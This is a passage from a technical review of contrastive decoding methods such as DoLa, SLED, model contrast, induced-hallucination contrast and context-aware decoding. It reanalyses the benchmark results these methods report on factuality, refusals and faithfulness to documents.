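| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 51.3 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
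| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 14.0 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

DoLa beat the raw baseline in ten of twelve comparisons but lost to the threshold baseline in all twelve. The apparent gain came from the threshold, which excludes improbable tokens that random sampling would sometimes pick, and DoLa's contrast between layers reduced that gain. Greedy decoding never picks such tokens, so adding the threshold to it changes nothing. On free-form TruthfulQA, DoLa beat the threshold baseline by 1 to 2 points in five of six comparisons, but in the sixth, which used the upper layers of Qwen 2.5, it scored almost 6 points lower.

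The benchmarks in these papers do not include SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions that OpenAI published in 2024. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are older and easier, but Llama 3.2 1B gets a third of TriviaQA right, so it still has plenty of room to improve.

### A better result on older base models

Sakai and colleagues report the most favourable recent results for DoLa. They repeated the original evaluation on the first LLaMA series, and then on the base versions of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On FACTOR's Wikipedia set, DoLa raised Mistral's accuracy from 60.6 to 64.6 per cent and Gemma's from 60.5 to 63.3. The set has 2,994 examples, so changes of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. On the news set, Gemma gained 0.8 points and Mistral did not change, as in the re-run by Da Silva and colleagues.

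However, the two Wikipedia baselines look odd. Mistral scored about 15 points higher than the older LLaMA-13B on news but 2 points lower on Wikipedia, and Gemma shows the same pattern. Something in the Wikipedia runs may have lowered both models' baseline scores, in which case DoLa could have been restoring points they had lost. Another team would need to repeat this test before the improvement could count as a gain in knowledge.

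On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, DoLa raised MC1 by 4 points and MC2 by 8 on Mistral, and MC1 by 5 and MC2 by 10 on Gemma. Da Silva and colleagues had found no change on Mistral. The missing softmax in the original scoring code could explain the disagreement. One piece of evidence is that on LLaMA-33B, DoLa's scores for the true answers to a question had a standard deviation of 31, a spread that would easily arise if the missing softmax gave every token a bonus. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa lowered MC2 and MC3 on all four instruction-tuned models they tested.

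### Invented software packages

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often models name software packages that do not exist when asked which ones to install for a task. A program can detect these errors by checking each name against a public index. The team gave nine models tasks in Python and JavaScript. DoLa lowered the rate of invented packages in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and language and raised it in the other ten.

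Some of these changes were large, but their direction could differ between languages even within one model. With Llama 3.1, the rate of invented packages fell from 23 to 17 per cent in Python but rose from 11 to 17 per cent in JavaScript. With Gemma 2, it barely changed in Python and fell from 14 to 8 per cent in JavaScript. If DoLa brought out what a model knows about real packages, one would expect it to help in both languages.

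### How SLED uses the layers

SLED, short for Self Logits Evolution Decoding, is the best-known attempt to improve on DoLa. Jianyi Zhang, Da-Cheng Juan and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024 and reported higher accuracy than DoLa on several model families and sizes, including chat versions. SLED uses all the early layers, rather than one as DoLa does, to estimate the factual knowledge stored in the model. It then moves the final prediction part of the way towards that estimate.

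For each token, SLED first reads the logits at every layer through the logit lens and keeps only the tokens with the highest final logits, typically the top 10 or 20. It then compares each early layer with the final one. Between the two, the logits have moved in some direction. SLED asks, for each candidate token, how closely that movement matches the direction in which training would have pushed the early logits if that token were the right answer. A close match gives the token a high weight. Combining the weights across layers produces an estimated distribution, L(x). With F(x) again for the final layer's probability, the correction is

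new logit of x = final logit of x + r × (L(x) − F(x))

where r, the evolution rate, sets the size of the step. This has the same form as one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model, except that it changes the logits for one token and leaves the model's weights alone.

In the earlier example, Seattle and Olympia have final probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40. If SLED's estimate gives them 0.20 and 0.70, and r is 2, Seattle's logit falls by 0.5 and Olympia's rises by 0.6. Olympia goes from 0.89 times as probable as Seattle to about 2.7 times as probable.

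SLED's correction is limited, unlike DoLa's ratio. L and F both lie between 0 and 1, so the logit gap between two tokens cannot change by more than 2r, or 4 logits at the rate of 2 that Zhang and colleagues used. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues collected, the right answer trailed by about 10 logits on average, so SLED at this rate could not have corrected a typical one. The same limit prevents SLED from overturning a right answer that leads by more than 2r.

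### What another team obtained with SLED

Zhang and colleagues, who did not develop SLED, adapted its code to newer models and consulted its developers. To check the code, they re-ran SLED with four Llama 2 models on StrategyQA and GSM8K. All eight scores were within 0.7 points of the published ones, which suggests that the code was sound. The check does not confirm the size of SLED's gains, because it includes no greedy decoding scores for comparison. On the newer models, they ran both SLED and greedy decoding. The table gives SLED's score minus the greedy decoding score, in percentage points.

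| Model | TruthfulQA, product | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −13.4 | −6.9 |
| GLM-4 9B Chat | −14.2 | +0.2 | −7.6 | −3.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | +1.3 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite Chat | −2.6 | +0.9 | −1.4 | −0.3 |

SLED made little difference to accuracy. Its best result on TruthfulQA was a gain of 1.3 points, and the loss on GLM-4 came almost entirely from less informative answers. On LongFact, precision rose slightly on three of the five models and changed by less than a point on all of them. Recall fell on all five, which a benchmark measuring only precision would not have shown. Llama 3.1's answers each contained about 17 fewer true claims. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SLED tends to end answers early.

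The team chose SLED's settings by their results on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, so settings chosen for factual questions might have done better. The result still differs sharply from the consistent gains that SLED's developers reported.

In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) used DoLa and SLED to test whether a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, which matters to anyone who plans to discard doubtful answers. They scored each method on how well confidence ranked the answers, with 100 for an ideal ranking. On TriviaQA, DoLa scored 1 to 2 points below greedy decoding on each of three tuned models. It also cut average entropy by 40 to 60 per cent, so the models became more confident, but their confidence was no better at separating good answers from bad.

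With SLED, the score for Llama 2 7B-Chat fell from 63 to −13, which would mean the model was more confident in its worse answers. The cause is probably the scoring rather than the method. The average negative log-probability of SLED's TriviaQA answers was −1,721, which would require probabilities above one. The program must have added up raw SLED scores without first applying a softmax to turn them into probabilities, much as the original TruthfulQA code did with DoLa.

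## Contrast between a stronger and a weaker model

DoLa often subtracts a layer that has not yet formed any prediction. A separate weaker model avoids that problem because it is a working language model. But the contrast then raises the score of any token to which the stronger model assigns a higher probability than the weaker one does, whatever the reason. The weaker model may be smaller, less trained, or a copy trained to give false answers. The contrast amplifies a different quality in each case, which need not be factual accuracy.

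### Smaller models and factual recall

O'Brien and Lewis paired the original LLaMA base models with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had the same architecture and training data. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-65B's score rose from 51.0 to 56.8 per cent, and the smaller models gained roughly 4 to 8 points. LLaMA-65B showed no consistent gain when the sample problems in the prompt left out the worked steps.

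Factual recall got slightly worse with contrastive decoding. LLaMA-65B fell from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA and from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. O'Brien and Lewis also read 100 TriviaQA answers from each method that the benchmark had marked wrong, and found that about half were right. Correcting for this raises both methods' scores but leaves a 2-point gap. They had reused their settings from the reasoning tasks, so a smaller contrast weight might have lowered the scores less.

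The formula gives a reason to expect some loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stronger model gives a well-known right answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.30, while the weaker model gives them 0.50 and 0.02. The ratios are 1.2 and 15. With a contrast weight of 0.5, the right answer scores 0.60 × √1.2 = 0.66 and the wrong one 0.30 × √15 = 1.16, so the model now answers wrongly. The contrast barely raises the score of a right answer when both models give it a similar probability, but it can greatly raise the score of a mistake that only the larger model is likely to make.

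### Refusals in the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with model contrast, using LLaMA-7B as the weaker model. On free-form TruthfulQA, model contrast gave the highest truthfulness score in their main results, 81.5 per cent for LLaMA-33B, but the model refused 62.7 per cent of the questions. Each table cell gives the percentage under greedy decoding, then with model contrast. The last row is an estimate from the first two.

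| Percentage | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 38.8 → 55.3 | 62.5 → 81.5 | 50.2 → 75.0 |
| Informative | 93.6 → 80.2 | 69.0 → 45.0 | 84.5 → 57.9 |
| Refusals | 6.7 → 20.3 | 38.1 → 62.7 | 19.1 → 44.6 |
| Truthful and informative, published | 32.4 → 44.4 | 31.7 → 36.7 | 34.8 → 43.4 |
| Truthful and informative, estimated | 32.4 → 35.5 | 31.5 → 26.5 | 34.7 → 32.9 |

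The published scores for model contrast are 5 to 12 points higher than those for greedy decoding, even with refusals counted, but the two sets of scores measure different things. The model contrast scores equal the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers (0.815 × 0.450 = 0.367 at 33B). The scores for greedy decoding and DoLa are lower than the corresponding product, and appear to be the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

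The share that were both can be estimated for model contrast too. If every uninformative answer counts as truthful, as a refusal does, then

truthful and informative = truthful + informative − 100

in percentages. This formula reproduces the published greedy scores to within 0.2 points and the DoLa scores to within 0.9. Applied to model contrast, it turns the three gains into a gain of 3 points at 13B and losses of 5 and 2 points at 33B and 65B. The estimate is a lower bound, but it would have to be far off to restore the published gains.

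Model contrast did make false answers rarer. At 65B, they fell from 50 to 25 per cent of all questions. The model gave about 27 fewer informative answers per hundred questions, and by this estimate only 2 of those would have been true. Withholding as many answers at random would have removed about 11 true ones, so the added refusals were mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. DoLa, as described earlier, made these models refuse less.

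The extra refusals probably arose because LLaMA-33B already refused far more often than LLaMA-7B under greedy decoding, on 38 per cent of the questions compared with 3 per cent. Suppose the larger model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.30 and the first word of a false answer 0.50, while the smaller model gives them 0.03 and 0.50. The ratios of the larger model's probabilities to the smaller model's are 10 for the refusal and 1 for the false answer, so contrastive decoding chooses the refusal. If the weaker model refused more often than the stronger one, contrastive decoding should reduce refusals instead.

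### Small gains and more caution in tuned models

Shi and colleagues compared decoding methods on Llama 2 7B-Chat. For contrastive decoding, they used an unfinished base version of TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, as the weaker model. FActScore rose from 44.7 to 46.1 per cent. This gain is small, and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once and needs no second model, reached 47.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues give no response rates, so it is unclear whether the model answered as many requests with contrastive decoding as without it.

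The AlpacaEval score rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, or about 39 more wins in 805 comparisons, and was the best result of the fourteen methods. The judge picks the answer it prefers, which may not be the more accurate one. The weaker model was smaller than the chat model and had not been trained to follow requests, so the contrast may have reinforced the style that the chat model learned in tuning. Both scores are the best obtained across five contrast weights.

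Sun found that increasing the contrast weight from 0.1 to 2.0 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share of truthful TruthfulQA answers from 84 to 93 per cent but lowered the share of informative ones from 76 to 42 per cent. The share of answers that were both fell from 66 to 40 per cent. Sun concludes that the contrast made the model more cautious without making it more accurate. The paper does not name the weaker model, so readers cannot check whether a difference in how often the two models refuse contributed to the result.

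The 66 per cent at the lowest weight looks like a gain, because greedy decoding scored 59 in Sun's main comparison. It is doubtful that the two figures are comparable. A weight of 0.1 barely changes the probabilities, yet truthfulness is 18 points higher than under greedy decoding. The published shares also show how many answers were neither truthful nor informative:

neither = 100 − truthful − informative + both

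This comes to 24 per cent for greedy decoding (100 − 66 − 69 + 59) but only 6 per cent at a contrast weight of 0.1 and 5 per cent at 2.0. In the main comparison, which includes model contrast only at a weight of 0.5, it is 3 per cent. It is between 13 and 35 per cent for every other method with all three shares. A different judge, or a different rule for marking refusals, would explain these low figures better than the contrast itself. The fall from 66 to 40 is more reliable, because the results follow one pattern across that range of weights.

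When the older LLaMA-65B became more cautious, nearly all the informative answers it stopped giving were false. The newer model gave 34 fewer informative answers per hundred questions at the highest weight than at the lowest, and 26 of those 34 would have been true. At the lowest weight, 87 per cent of its informative answers were already true, and the same caution removes more true answers when a model is usually right.

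Scoring only the questions that a model answers would hide this drawback. *DeCoRe* (2024), a paper on another contrastive method, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 44 per cent of TruthfulQA questions under ordinary decoding. The model gave truthful and informative answers to 60 per cent of the questions it did answer, which is about a third of all the questions. The paper warns against comparing decoding methods by their scores on answered questions alone, because the model answers a different set of questions under each method.

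Model contrast is also harder to apply than DoLa. The two models must share a vocabulary, and Shi and colleagues left the method out of their tests on Mistral, Qwen, Llama 3 and other families because suitable weaker models were hard to find. With TinyLlama as the weaker model, decoding took about 1.4 times as long as greedy decoding.

### A weaker model trained to hallucinate

One way to get a weaker model that differs from the stronger one only in accuracy is to train it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that re-ran SLED, did this in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* and called the method induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD). They trained a model on 10,000 questions with false answers from HaluEval, a dataset produced partly with ChatGPT, and subtracted its predictions from those of an ordinary chat model.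 They also tried several other weaker models against Llama 2 7B-Chat, with these results on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

| Weaker model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary scoring) | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| The same chat model, with a prompt asking for false information | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, base version | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| A 1.3B model trained to hallucinate | 43.0 | 65.6 | 38.2 |
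| Llama 2 7B trained to hallucinate | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

The 8.7-point gain on MC1 amounts to about 71 more questions answered correctly, far too many to attribute to chance. But hallucination training accounts for only part of it. According to the appendix, the team trained the hallucinating model from the base version of Llama 2 7B, not the chat version. Subtracting the unmodified base version already gained 4.2 points, almost half the total. This part of the gain comes from the difference between the two training stages and requires no false answers. Training on only 1,000 false answers gave an MC1 of 39.1, lower than with the unmodified base version, so a little hallucination training seems to have made the contrast worse.

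ICD also helped other models. MC1 rose from 37.8 to 48.5 on Llama 2 13B-Chat, from 37.7 to 51.0 on Llama 2 70B-Chat, and from 34.9 to 45.8 on Baichuan2-7B-Chat. The largest gain was on Mistral 7B Instruct, from 39.1 to 58.5. No gain from DoLa on a tuned model was nearly as large as these.

The false answers used for training could overlap with the test. Zhang and colleagues found no exact matches between HaluEval and TruthfulQA and no shared ten-word sequences. This rules out copying, but the check would miss a reworded version of the same misconception. The MC1 results are more reassuring, because they hardly changed with the form of the training data. MC1 was still 46.2 with false dialogues and 45.2 with false summaries in place of questions and answers. MC2 and MC3 were 4 to 5 points lower with those data, so resemblance to the test did help on those two scores.

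Answer length could also explain some of ICD's gain on MC2, though probably little of its gain on MC1, if the scoring omitted the softmax. That omission favors longer answers, which can raise MC2 while lowering MC1. In the same experiments, DoLa raised MC2 on Llama 2 7B-Chat by 6 points but lowered MC1 by 5. The formula for ICD includes a softmax, but the team took its TruthfulQA settings from DoLa and may have taken the scoring code as well.

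The settings also limit what the TruthfulQA gains can say about text that a model writes itself. ICD scores a token as

score(x) = b × log S(x) − log W(x)

On TruthfulQA, the team set b to 1 and the plausibility threshold to zero. The score is then just the ratio of the two probabilities, and nothing excludes a token such as "NetMessage". This score can rank existing answers but would be a poor way to write new ones. For biographies, the team set b to 2, equivalent to a contrast weight of 1, and the threshold to 0.1.

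The gain there was much smaller, with FActScore for Llama 2 7B-Chat rising from 63.8 to 66.3 per cent. The model wrote a biography for only 37.5 per cent of the people under greedy decoding and 36.1 per cent with ICD, so refusals could matter a good deal. Multiplying the response rate by the number of statements per biography and by the score gives roughly the number of supported statements per person asked about. The table gives this estimate for ICD and for two ordinary contrasts from the same paper, in which the 7B chat model is the weaker one.

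| Llama 2 chat model and contrast | Response rate (%) | FActScore | Supported statements | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, with ICD | 37.5 → 36.1 | 63.8 → 66.3 | 10.9 → 11.2 | 6.2 → 5.7 |
| 13B, minus 7B | 77.0 → 74.2 | 52.5 → 53.5 | 15.2 → 15.8 | 13.8 → 13.7 |
| 70B, minus 7B | 50.5 → 62.2 | 64.4 → 60.3 | 13.9 → 18.3 | 7.7 → 12.0 |

ICD still shows a gain when refusals are counted. For each person asked about, the model with ICD made slightly more supported statements and about 9 per cent fewer unsupported ones. GPT-4, as a judge, also found the ICD biography more factual for 32 people and less factual for 17, with 31 ties. The evidence is still weak, because the paper gives no confidence interval for the gain of 2.5 points. If scores for single biographies have a standard deviation of about 20 points, an average over 180 of them has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

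No independent team seems to have re-run ICD on free-form answers, which could settle much of this. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) list ICD among their baselines in *DHI*, but they probably copied the figures from Zhang and colleagues, because the scores for greedy decoding, DoLa and ordinary model contrast all match to within a tenth of a point. Their own method lowers the probability of correct answers during training instead of teaching particular false ones, because they suspect that ICD's weaker model learns only a narrow range of errors. It averages 53.2 over the three TruthfulQA scores, one point above the average of ICD's published scores. *HICD* (2025) induces hallucinations by dispersing the model's attention, then applies the same formula as O'Brien and Lewis.

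### Two models of similar ability

Under ordinary scoring, the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models had almost the same MC1 scores (37.6, 37.8 and 37.7). When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the 7B chat model from the larger two, MC1 fell by 9.6 points at 13B and by 4.0 at 70B. Subtracting the 7B base model, which scored only 28.7, from 7B-Chat worked much better, although the two are the same size. The weaker model therefore has to be worse at the task being tested, and a smaller model is not always worse.

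When two models are about equally good, the ratio of their probabilities reflects accidental differences. Suppose the 13B model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a right answer and 0.20 to a wrong one, and the 7B model assigns them 0.41 and 0.17. Both models prefer the right answer, but the ratios are 0.98 for the right answer and 1.18 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer scores higher. With a contrast weight of 0.5, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.22, and the right answer would still rank first. The losses on MC1 therefore come partly from using the ratio alone.

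A partner too close in ability also did harm in other experiments. O'Brien and Lewis found that a 7B partner lowered LLaMA-65B's score on GSM8K, while the 1.5B partner raised it. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, using LLaMA-7B as the partner lowered the 13B model's StrategyQA score by 6 points and the 33B model's by 3, and left the 65B model's unchanged. On GSM8K, though, all three models lost 5 to 8 points, so a wider gap does not always help.

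Shi and colleagues used TinyLlama as the weaker model and varied the size of the stronger one. On GSM8K, the gain for the base versions of Llama 2 rose from 3.3 points at 7B to 4.6 at 13B and 6.5 at 70B. For the chat versions, the gains at the same sizes were 1.7, 2.1 and 0.3. The gain therefore rose steadily with the size gap only for the base models. GSM8K also tests reasoning, where model contrast had worked best from the start.

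On biographies, the 70B and 7B chat models differed mainly in how often they refused. Their FActScores were nearly equal, at 64.4 for the 70B model and 63.8 for the 7B, but the 7B model declined 62 per cent of the requests and the 70B model about half. Subtracting the 7B model made the 70B model answer more often. The contrast had the opposite effect in the first LLaMA series, where the weaker model was the one that seldom refused. The 70B model's FActScore fell by 4 points, while it made about 30 per cent more supported statements and 56 per cent more unsupported ones per person asked about. The 13B model does not fit this account, because it refused far less often than the 7B model but answered slightly fewer requests after the contrast.

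## Contrast between a prompt with its evidence and without it

Contrasting two models can amplify any difference between them, including how often each refuses. Context-aware decoding uses the same model for both predictions, once with a document in the prompt and once without, so the document is the only difference.

### The first results

Shi and colleagues, who introduced context-aware decoding, tested it on six base models and two sizes of Google's instruction-tuned FLAN-T5. They scored news summaries with FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency with the article. The other three tests count exact answers. In Natural Questions, each question came with a document containing the answer. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in that document with a random alternative and counts the replacement as correct. MemoTrap asks for a familiar proverb with a different last word, such as "early" after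 "Better late than", and the instruction takes the place of the document. Each cell gives the score under ordinary decoding, then with context-aware decoding.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 77.8 → 84.1 | 47.2 → 64.9 | 29.2 → 32.2 | 18.8 → 36.9 | 32.5 → 44.5 |
| OPT 30B | 81.7 → 87.0 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 |
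| GPT-Neo 3B | 80.5 → 87.5 | 54.0 → 65.1 | 31.9 → 39.9 | 19.1 → 41.2 | 22.5 → 47.3 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 68.3 → 77.5 | 42.2 → 63.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 80.2 → 90.8 | 53.5 → 73.4 | 22.3 → 33.6 | 11.7 → 36.7 | 23.8 → 57.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 90.2 → 93.9 | 31.9 → 35.9 | 81.8 → 80.3 | 71.4 → 73.3 | 69.2 → 72.2 |
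| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

Context-aware decoding improved all six base models on all five tests, but their scores started very low. LLaMA-13B answered only 22 per cent of ordinary questions correctly even when its document contained the answer, so a method that forces a model to use its document had many errors to correct. FLAN-T5 already answered more than 80 per cent correctly, and context-aware decoding made it slightly worse. Shi and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5's training had included Natural Questions, which makes its result a poor guide to other tuned models.

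An independent reproduction, *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), confirmed that the method reduces factual errors in summaries but slows decoding. It tested no model with more than 11 billion parameters.

### Faithfulness when the document is wrong

The largest relative gains in the table are on NQ-Swap, where the answer scored as correct is false. One question asks how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has. The original document gives the true number, 23, but the altered one gives 10, and a model that answers 23 is marked wrong. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7, which means it repeated the false answers in the altered documents almost four times as often.

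The formula boosts a planted error just as it boosts a correction. Suppose a model gives "23" a probability of 0.60 and "10" a probability of 0.02 without the document, and the altered document changes these to 0.50 and 0.30. Greedy decoding still answers "23". With a contrast weight of 1, "23" gets a score of 0.50 × 0.50/0.60 = 0.42 and "10" gets 0.30 × 0.30/0.02 = 4.5, so the model gives the false answer, "10".

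NQ-Swap is a reasonable test of faithfulness to the document, which Shi and colleagues set out to improve. Faithfulness is a good measure of factuality only when the document is more reliable than the model's memory, as with recent news. If the document is outdated or wrong, greater faithfulness makes the output less factual.

### Newer and instruction-tuned models

In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) re-ran context-aware decoding on four newer base models and their tuned versions. They used greedy decoding and kept the original contrast weight of 1 for questions. Besides NQ-Swap, they tested five datasets with unaltered documents: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and TabMWP (which requires arithmetic on tables). For PopQA, they kept only questions where the retrieved text contained the right answer. The table averages results across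 the five unaltered datasets. Their own method, also called AdaCAD, varies the contrast weight.

| Model | NQ-Swap: greedy | Fixed weight | AdaCAD | Five ordinary sets: greedy | Fixed weight | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9 | 80.4 | 67.8 | 56.6 | 47.5 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8 | 77.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 43.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.7 | 81.3 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 50.7 | 68.4 |
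| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 54.1 | 26.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 13B-Chat | 50.2 | 71.2 | 57.7 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.9 | 71.2 | 67.4 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 59.2 | 66.4 | 60.8 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 58.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 64.7 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

The gain on contradictory documents replicates on all eight models, including both 70B models, and averages 23 points on the base models and 10 on the tuned ones. On ordinary documents, the fixed weight lowers the base models' scores by an average of 19 points and the tuned models' by 2. The largest drops are on TriviaQA, where Llama 3 8B falls from 86 to 40 per cent and Mistral from 80 to 24.

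These newer models also follow documents much better without context-aware decoding. Under greedy decoding, they gave the swapped-in answer about half the time or more, compared with about a tenth of the time for the first LLaMA models. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, since Wang and colleagues told the models to use only the references supplied. The fault that context-aware decoding corrects was therefore less common in these tests, whatever the cause.

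Tuned models gain less and lose less than base models, which is consistent with their greater confidence. However, exact-match scoring complicates comparisons between the two. Llama 3 70B scored 90 per cent on TriviaQA and its tuned version scored 64 per cent, probably because the tuned model worded its answers differently.

### The cost when document and memory agree

Ordinary question sets mix documents that agree with the model's memory and documents that contradict it. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B a set of 500 questions without any document, then wrote the model's answers into the documents. This guaranteed that each document agreed with the model's memory, even when both were wrong.

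| Decoding on Llama 3 70B | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

The fixed weight gained 28.0 points where there was a conflict and lost 24.2 where there was none. If a share p of the documents contradicts the model's memory, the method breaks even when

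28.0 × p = 24.2 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.46. By these figures, nearly half of all documents would have to contradict the model before the fixed weight paid for itself, even for a user who cares only about faithfulness.

A document can change the output even when it supports the answer the model would have given without it. The contrast has no effect if the predictions with and without the document are identical, because every ratio is then one. But adding a document also changes which wording is most probable and raises the probability of every name it contains. Wang and colleagues compared the ranking of the 20 most probable tokens before and after the contrast. The rank correlation was 0.56 when the document conflicted with the model's answer and 0.57 when it did not, so the fixed weight disturbed the ranking about as much when there was nothing to correct.

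In one of their examples, the question is how many steps the CN Tower has. Decoding with the fixed weight produced the answer that Brendan Keenoy had climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds, a detail from the document that does not answer the question. Suppose "Brendan" has a probability of 0.02 with the document and one in ten million without it. The ratio is 200,000, enough to outweigh any sensible answer. A plausibility threshold of 0.1 would exclude that token whenever the top token had a probability above 0.2, but context-aware decoding has no such threshold.

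A smaller fixed weight reduced the loss in performance but did not produce a gain. Wang and colleagues tuned the weight for Llama 3 8B on 500 validation questions from each of the five ordinary sets, and chose 0.25 or 0.5. The average score rose from 43.3 to 59.2. Greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a weight of zero, averaged 62.9 and scored higher on every set.

### Adaptive weights

AdaCAD sets the contrast weight at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document:

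β = JSD(D, N)

With logarithms to base 2, the weight lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier World Cup example, the document raised "Three" from 0.05 to 0.35 and lowered "Two" from 0.70 to 0.45. If all other tokens are treated as a single token, the divergence, and therefore the weight, is about 0.11. "Three" then has a score of 0.35 × 7^0.11 ≈ 0.44 and "Two" about 0.43, so the right answer scores slightly higher. The fixed weight of 1 gave "Three" a probability of 0.89.

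AdaCAD avoids most of this loss. It stayed within 2 points of greedy decoding on the five ordinary sets for all eight models, and the base models gained 10 to 15 points on NQ-Swap. The tuned models gained only 4 points there on average, and Mistral's score fell slightly. The paper's headline gain over greedy decoding, 2.4 points averaged over base models and question sets, comes almost entirely from NQ-Swap, where the documents contradict the model.

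COIECD, a rival method from Yuan and colleagues, first classifies each case as a conflict or not and then applies one of two decoding rules. In Wang and colleagues' runs on base models, COIECD gained 1 to 5 points on NQ-Swap. On the ordinary datasets, it gained 2 points on Llama 2 13B and lost 2 to 8 points on the other three models. These runs used the settings its developers recommended, so tuning might improve the results.

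Neither adaptive method can determine whether the document or the model's memory is right. AdaCAD's weight peaked at 0.45 on average for the false documents in NQ-Swap, compared with 0.28 for documents that agreed with the model, so it shifted the output more strongly toward the false documents.

### Summaries against a greedy baseline

The original summary results have a weaker baseline than the question results. Shi and colleagues generated summaries by random sampling, both with and without the contrast, and a contrast makes sampling less random. If the prediction without the article gave every token the same probability, their weight of 0.5 would leave

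P(x) ∝ D(x)^1.5

which is the same as sampling at a temperature of two thirds. Tokens with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 would move to 0.65 and 0.35, although the contrast had contributed no information. Some of the gain could therefore come simply from choosing fewer improbable tokens.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this effect is large. On Llama 3 70B, replacing sampling with greedy decoding raised the overlap with reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by at least 6 points. Context-aware decoding had raised the same measure by about 6 points on the LLaMA models. The next table uses greedy decoding as the baseline instead, and compares its AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary, with that of context-aware decoding at a fixed weight of 0.5. In TofuEval, the model must summarise meetings and interviews with a focus on one topic.

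| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.3 → 89.0 | 85.2 → 82.4 | 66.1 → 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.3 → 91.4 | 83.7 → 86.9 | 68.2 → 83.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4 → 91.0 | 85.3 → 84.3 | 76.7 → 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8 → 90.6 | 58.8 → 84.9 | 63.1 → 67.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 88.2 → 88.5 | 82.4 → 86.5 | 78.6 → 79.9 |

On news articles, the scores of the three Llama base models changed by at most about 3 points. Mistral gained much more, but its greedy XSUM score was far below the others and the contrast only raised it to their level. On TofuEval, every base model clearly improved, and the tuned model gained 1 point. The method therefore does more than reproduce the effect of greedy decoding, at least when a base model has to pick out a minor topic from a long transcript.

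### Stricter controls on models that read images

Researchers have examined this confusion between contrast and reduced randomness most closely in models that take images and text, which often mention objects that are not in the picture. The usual contrastive remedy runs the model again on a degraded input and subtracts the result. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention. All three also apply a plausibility threshold.

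*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the threshold alone could explain the gains. The control method samples each token from those that pass the threshold, using the model's ordinary probabilities and no contrast. The table gives the percentage of 500 image descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image, so lower is better.

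| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
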